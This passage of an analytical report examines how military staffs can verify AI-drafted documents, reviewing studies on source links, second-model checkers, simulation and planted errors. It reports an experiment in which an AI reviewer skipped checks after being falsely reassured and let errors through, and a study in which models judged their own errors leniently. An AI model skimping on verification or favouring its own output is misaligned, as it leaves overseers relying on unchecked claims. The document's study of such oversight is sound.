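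GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the principles of Responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's output (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)). Ten selected projects can't represent the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had reported, and some of the ten involved recognising targets, a very different task from drafting emails.

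The office's job is to write guidance, develop tests and spread lessons between the services. Its vacancies may help explain why common rules have been slow to appear, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of drafts, since even a full staff of ten could not read the drafts of a million people. Common training is also unfinished. A year after GenAI.mil opened, the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was still working on requirements that *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) describes as "very basic". The Marine Corps has moved faster, since Semper Admin Portal lists a mandatory basic course.

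### Is existing responsibility enough?

One argument against more rules is that officers already answer for what they sign. A captain who sends out a false report can't blame the sergeant who typed it or the chatbot that wrote it. The Army likewise holds users responsible for products and decisions made with AI's help. It also discourages commands from banning the tools.

If detailed rules require officers to log every prompt, even for an email about parking, many will stop logging, and some will go back to a public chatbot, where the military has less control over the data. The existing rule is probably enough for most routine correspondence.

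Relying on the signer to check has a serious weakness for documents that lead to action, because even a signer with every reason to check may not know which statement needs checking. In Birmingham, the most senior level of the police force approved a report that included an invented football match.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as a sentence passes through a staff. The Marine Corps holds the user of the AI assistant accountable, while Army doctrine holds the commander responsible for everything the staff does. At the ford, the analyst, the logistics officer, the planner and the commander all share some of the blame, but only the analyst knew that the depth came from a chatbot. An inquiry could sort this out, but only after the accident.

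More rules will not help if nobody can tell whether people follow them. In Judge Neals's chambers, an intern used ChatGPT despite a policy against it. A rule requiring human review is also hard to check, because a reviewed draft may look exactly like an unreviewed one. A rule requiring sources for important facts is easier to enforce, because any reader can see when a source is missing. A citation shows the next person where to check the fact, though it doesn't prove that the writer opened the source.

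Such a rule need not cancel out the time AI saves. If Emil Michael's five-hour report to Congress contained 200 factual statements, checking each one against its source for five minutes would add about 17 hours. The total would be 22 hours, still nearly 90 percent less than the original 200 hours. If a staff has one free officer and an hour before an order is due, it can make only 12 such checks, so it has to check the facts that would change the plan if they were wrong.

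## Ways of checking a draft and the evidence for them

### Choosing what to check

A check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a statement is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error, *L* is the time lost if the error gets through, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose a statement has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, and a five-minute check would find the error 80 percent of the time. If the error would lead to an hour of rework, the check saves an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × 60, or 1.4 minutes, and isn't worth making. If the error would lead to 40 staff-hours of rework, the check saves an average of 58 minutes. The check breaks even when the error would lead to about three and a half hours of rework.

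Rough guesses at these numbers are enough to show that a bridge's load limit should be checked before the spelling of a village's name. Nobody on a staff knows the numbers exactly, and no commander would measure a driver's death in staff-hours. The loss from an error also changes as a statement moves through the staff, so a planner who sends trucks across a ford should apply the rule again, even if the analyst who first reported the ford's depth was right not to check it.

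High stakes don't make a check useful if it cannot find the error. For example, an officer can reread a draft many times without discovering that a plausible depth is wrong.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this reasoning to how long a check should last. He assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent looking. It is then worth looking until the chance that the draft goes out with an error has fallen to κ/(*L* − *R*), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, *L* is the loss if an error goes out, and *R* is the time it takes to repair one. If κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *L* is 600 minutes, the stopping point is 0.85 percent. Because the formula does not include the model's error rate, a checker who followed it would finish sooner with a better model but send out the same share of faulty drafts, until the model became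 so accurate that checking was no longer worthwhile. Nobody has tested this prediction on people.

Researchers have tested source links, AI reviewers and planted errors, but almost never with military staffs. Other practices, such as naming an officer to validate each type of product, are so far only advice. The intelligence staff of one Air Force wing still lists the basic problem as an open research question, asking in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* how to verify that a model's summaries meet the sourcing standards of ICD 203.

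### Comparing each statement with its source

The checker opens the original document and compares its numbers, units, dates and conditions with those in the draft. This exposes invented sources, wrong figures and caveats in the same passage that the model left out. It can't expose an error in the source itself, such as a survey of the wrong bridge.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) timed this kind of check. They gave 162 Americans AI-extracted answers about three short articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

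| What people could see | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 91% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 84% |
| A model's explanation | 25 seconds | 40% | 98% |

The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the averages Irons and colleagues report. People with the explanation were the fastest and missed most of the errors. The model had instructions to justify every answer, including the false ones, but its output sometimes included objections. For simple facts, the retrieved paragraphs were a good substitute for the full article. People with the full article tended to do better on lists and summaries that drew on several parts of the text.

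People accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers even with the article open. They were members of the public with no stake in the result, so an engineer checking a bridge would probably take more care. But the participants already had the right document, whereas an officer may spend most of a five-minute check finding it.

A checker needs to confirm that a number in the draft refers to the same thing in the source, not just that it appears there. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers by AI research agents in which a real result is attached to the wrong quantity. For example, a bridge survey might give 40 as both a load limit in tons and a length in metres, so a checker who looked only for "40" could miss that a draft had confused the two. Software that compares text can make the same mistake. SCILIRE, the system in *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific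 Datasets* (2026), scores how closely each AI-extracted entry matches the wording of its source. This quickly finds entries with no basis in the source, but "40 tons" would score well even if the full phrase in the survey were "40 tons in dry weather".

Omissions are even harder to check for. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a summary can reverse its source's meaning by leaving things out, even if every statement in it comes from the source. It cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of cases and omissions in 3.45 percent. If staff summaries are similar, someone who checks a draft line by line is looking for hallucinations, the less common problem.

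### A checker who starts from the source

The officer who checks the draft should not be the one who wrote the request to the assistant, because the requester already has an idea of the answer. The checker should open the sources before reading the model's reasoning. This method takes a second person's time, and it fails if both officers rely on the same bad survey.

Trials support parts of this advice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked 125 high school graduates to judge a model's answers to science problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61 percent of the right ones and about 53 percent of the wrong ones. When people also saw an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, these figures rose to 75 and 58 percent. People who saw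 arguments for and against the answer accepted 68 percent of the right ones and 47 percent of the wrong ones.

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could explain differences of this size. Palod and colleagues also conclude that a model's step-by-step reasoning persuades people without informing them, but their figures support this less well. People who saw the reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only about two points more of the wrong ones. The study applies best to readers who can't check an answer themselves, such as a commander at a briefing, and less to an officer who can open the survey and doesn't need either kind of argument.

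Checkers can still miss errors when they are shown everything the model did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when an AI agent's steps filled a long display. A new design that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

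Having a new reader review the draft doesn't help much either, unless that reader checks it against its sources. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an appeal in which a lawyer had filed a brief with invented court cases and the trial judge had then relied on them in an order. The judge was a new reader with good reason to be careful, but evidently nobody looked the cases up.

### Marks and links that last

In this method, every model-written sentence carries a mark and a link to its source passage. The mark stays until a named person has checked the sentence, and the link and the checker's name stay in every later version. If someone changes the sentence, the check no longer counts. A label on the whole document, which the Army recommends, can't show each sentence's source, who checked it, or whether it still needs checking.

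The best evidence is for linking phrases in a summary to the matching passages in its source. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed people medical notes beside AI summaries that contained real hallucinations. Participants correctly answered 12.5 percent of questions about the false content when the summary was ordinary text, and 70 percent when pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the notes. With accurate summaries, the share rose from 75 to 90 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

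This is a large effect, though only 20 people completed the study and the questions were deliberately tricky. A language model generated the links. Doctors examined 159 of them and found that 129 were completely right, 18 matched the source only loosely and 12 were wrong. A wrong link can still help if it leads the reader to a passage that contradicts the summary.

A reader can also use the links in reverse, by highlighting every source passage that the summary covers and looking at what remains. This is one of the few quick ways to search for omissions, although Kambhamettu and colleagues did not test it separately.

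Their readers worked with one fixed summary. In a headquarters the text keeps changing, and Laban and colleagues' editing tests showed how much damage models can do when they edit a document. Asking another model whether two versions still mean the same is a poor safeguard. Laban and colleagues tested general-purpose measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, and none explained more than a quarter of the variation in the damage their own software measured. A word processor's comparison tool shows every change after a small edit, but it is little use once a model has reorganised the whole document.

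*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tested AI systems on identical content in four document formats and found that the format alone could change a system's decision and the evidence it relied on. If staff check a text document and then have an AI assistant work from a PDF of it, they should check the results again.

### Letting people reason and the model format

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division divided the work differently in an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains from its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described it for West Point's Modern War Institute. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer talked through a complicated defence for twenty minutes, and the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and an AI tool turned the transcript into a brigade order in the Army's format.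 The staff had a first draft thirty minutes later.

The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander had built the course of action by hand, without asking the AI for options. During the exercise, the brigade produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours. The captains say most brigades take considerably longer.

This method makes the order easier to check, because the people who can say what it should contain were in the room and have a transcript to compare it with. When a general chat assistant invents a plan, nobody has heard the plan discussed and there is no transcript to check it against.

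But formatting can also introduce errors. Over the planning cycle, the captains saw wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, and invented names for control measures, the lines and points on a map that coordinate movement. Some travel times were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains don't say which errors came from the transcript and which from other uses, such as extracting tasks from the division's order. Transcripts can easily cause errors. Software can hear "fifteen" as "fifty", and if a planner says "cross at 0400, no, 0430", the transcript will contain both times.

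The section chiefs caught these errors, which the captains credit to training and discipline. The account doesn't say how many errors were caught or missed, and there was no comparison brigade, so it shows that the method is workable but not how accurate it is. The captains think a brigade is better off without AI tools until it has one master version of each product, version control and named validators.

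Accurate transcription and drafting do not correct the plans officer's own mistakes. If he wrongly believes that trucks can use the ford, both the transcript and the order will repeat the error.

The same brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early, and took them to a staff meeting. Writing questions is a safer use of a model's inventiveness than writing statements, because a bad question only wastes a minute, while a bad statement may end up in the order.

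### A second model as checker

AI models can review drafts cheaply. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review the papers. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In an earlier test, *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60 percent of 90 mistakes planted in papers on AI. Human researchers also examined 316 errors it reported in real papers and found that 83 percent of the reports were correct.

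Both results compare well with those of human reviewers in journal trials, who caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, though the papers and errors differed. The difficulty is that someone on the staff would have to read all the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 on the ten papers, and all eleven systems together made more than 3,600, or about 360 per paper. Many were surely duplicates, and some pointed to faults in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

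When a staff checks a draft with several models, pooling their objections works well because only one model has to detect an error, but their agreement is not reliable proof that the draft is correct. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on such questions as whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. Because the models made the same mistakes, their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

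That test used sentences on which people often disagree, and it counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Models should make fewer errors on clear factual claims. But the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better, so adding models to the panel helps little.

If a staff has only one model, asking it to review its own draft is the weakest option. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors.

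A checker can expose some errors without an answer key by asking a model separately about two contradictory claims, such as that the ford is less than a metre deep and that it is a metre or deeper. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and that this test could establish that at least 11 percent were false. The test can't detect a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that confidently but wrongly puts the ford's depth at 0.7 metres both times.

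A second model catches many more errors when it checks the draft against its sources. In Lijo's experiment, a Claude model reviewed AI-written briefs on company results. Each brief had nine figures, and some had one planted error. The reviewer could use a tool to look up the original accounts, one line at a time. It caught 32 percent of the errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure.

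The reviewer was easy to mislead when it could decide for itself whether to check. Lijo told it that each lookup took three minutes and that an error that got through would waste ten hours. When it was also told, correctly, that 30 percent of drafts contained an error, no errors got through. When it was falsely told 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5 percent of briefs. Under the rule for choosing checks, skipping the lookups would have been right if the 3 percent rate were true, because 27 minutes of lookups would have saved only 18 minutes. Warning the model to treat the rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

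This small experiment used one reviewer model and simple numbers in tidy accounts, but it suggests instructing an AI reviewer to open every source and telling it nothing reassuring about the draft.

### Testing the plan in simulation

A simulation can reveal that a plan won't work even if it is clearly written. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) presents a system that writes plans for an air attack and runs them repeatedly against simulated air defences. The attackers follow the plan exactly, while the defender predicts where the important aircraft will go and responds.

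The team compared the simulation's ranking of seven plans with rankings that a language model and human experts made from the written plans. The language model ranked one plan fourth, but it came sixth in the simulation, where it led to severe losses. The experts' ranking differed from the simulation's only in the order of the top two plans.

That comparison treats the simulation as the truth, and the results depend heavily on how the enemy is simulated. One plan succeeded 62 percent of the time against a defender without the prediction model, 90 percent against one with a poorly trained version, and 53 percent against one with the final version. The battlefield is also two-dimensional, and each run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds.

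Simulation does not verify the facts behind a plan. Every run starts from a list of positions, ammunition and weapon types that the software does not check. If someone enters 0.7 metres as the depth of the ford, the simulated trucks will cross it every time, whatever its real depth. Thousands of runs would make the staff more confident without adding any evidence about the river.

A staff could use the same software to decide which facts to check. It could run the plan with a ford 0.7 metres deep and again with one 1.4 metres deep. If the plan succeeds at both depths, checking the depth is less urgent. If it fails only at the greater depth, somebody should measure the ford.

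### Training, warnings and planted errors

Training and warnings are the cheapest measures and have the weakest evidence behind them. The doctors in the Pakistan trial followed bad advice despite a 20-hour course. One kind of warning has shown some benefit. In a study cited by Irons and colleagues, people trusted an assistant less and were more accurate when it expressed doubt in the first person.

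A trainer can measure how well a staff checks drafts by planting known errors in them, counting how many the reviewers catch and removing the rest before anyone uses the documents. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted errors, their catch rate is about 60 percent, although with so few errors it could be anywhere from about 40 to 77 percent. If they also find 12 real errors in the same drafts, there were probably about 20 real errors, so about eight remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, but subtle errors may well be harder to find.

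The method gives a commander a value for *d* that doesn't depend on the reviewers' confidence. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors (29 percent of the smallest and 55 percent of the largest) and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings only 21 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, close to the 17 percent when it was right. A reviewer may notice a problem and leave it in place, so a review form should ask for the correction.

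No one has tested in staff work whether planted errors also keep reviewers alert over months of mostly clean drafts. The main danger is that a trainer will forget to remove one, leaving a false statement in an order.

### One paragraph from draft to correction

An AI assistant might write this paragraph for a brigade's decision briefing: "The bridge can carry 40-ton vehicles. The ford upstream is 0.7 metres deep and passable for trucks. The enemy is withdrawing from the town. The 2nd Battalion will cross first." An engineer who did not write it then opens the sources to check it.

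| Draft | What the engineer finds | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge can carry 40-ton vehicles. | The survey's limit is for one vehicle at a time in dry weather, and it has rained for two days. | The survey of 3 May allows 40 tons on the bridge, one vehicle at a time, in dry weather. The limit after rain is unknown. |
| The ford is 0.7 metres deep and passable for trucks. | The link leads to a survey of another crossing. Nobody has measured this one. | A patrol measured the ford at 1.4 metres at 1600 today, too deep for the supply trucks. |
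| The enemy is withdrawing. | A patrol counted 20 trucks leaving at night and did not learn why. | About 20 trucks left the town last night. Their purpose is unknown. |
| The 2nd Battalion will cross first. | The plan has the 3rd Battalion first. | The 3rd Battalion will cross first. |
| (Nothing) | The bridge survey also warns of soft ground on the far bank. | Vehicles may need matting on the far bank. |

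The engineer can check the documents in about fifteen minutes, but no document gives the depth of the ford. Sending three soldiers on a three-hour patrol to check it would take nine staff-hours. Until they return, the engineer can accurately write only "The depth of the ford is unknown." If there is an even chance that the ford is too deep, and the patrol would almost certainly find out, the trip is worth making to avoid any loss above about 19 staff-hours, and trucks stuck in a river would cause a far larger loss.

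The corrected paragraph is more than twice as long and less decisive. An officer who shortens it for a slide has to keep the date of the survey, the weather condition and both uses of "unknown".

### Is checking quicker than writing?

In 2023, analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, argued that a knowledgeable person should always check an AI-written plan. Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT* reported their view that staffs would still save a lot of time, because checking a plan is much faster than writing one from scratch.

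Some newer evidence supports them. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. But a reviewer who rejects a draft still has to do the task. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to their colleagues' 39 percent of the time. Lijo calculates that if they had to redo the rest from scratch, the whole process would be only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, compared with 3.56 times as fast if repairs took no time. Drafts from newer models need fewer repairs, but the review time doesn't fall unless reviewers check less.

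Surveys of office workers suggest that checking and correcting AI output takes up a large part of the time AI saves. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) describes a study by Workday, a software company, in which most employees said AI saved them one to seven hours a week. According to Quartz, the 3,200 people surveyed lost about 37 percent of that time to correcting and rewriting poor output. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports another survey, in which people saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six on checking, fixing and rerunning requests.

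These are people's own estimates, and it isn't clear whether the six hours should be subtracted from the 11. Both surveys show a saving even on the less favourable reading. But they count the time people spent checking, not the time proper checking would have taken, so someone who checks nothing reports the largest saving. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants without AI took 38 minutes on the problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Those with AI finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner but gave more wrong answers. Lijo calculates that this saved time overall only if a client could undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes.

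The 2023 claim holds for documents whose errors a knowledgeable reader can spot just by reading, such as an award citation for someone the reader supervises or an order that puts the plans officer's own words into the standard format. It also holds for a long report with a few important figures and sources close at hand. Volunteers who had the full article took 46 seconds per fact, and at that pace an officer could check forty simple facts in about half an hour.

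Checking a short, dense summary may take as long as writing one. Kambhamettu and colleagues had doctors validate AI summaries of about 150 words against notes of about 300. Each pair typically took them 10 to 25 minutes, including checking the links and proposing corrections, and a doctor could probably have written the summary in that time. Checking also saves little work on an intelligence estimate that draws on thirty reports. The checker has to read all thirty to find out what the model left out, and that reading is most of the work of writing the estimate.
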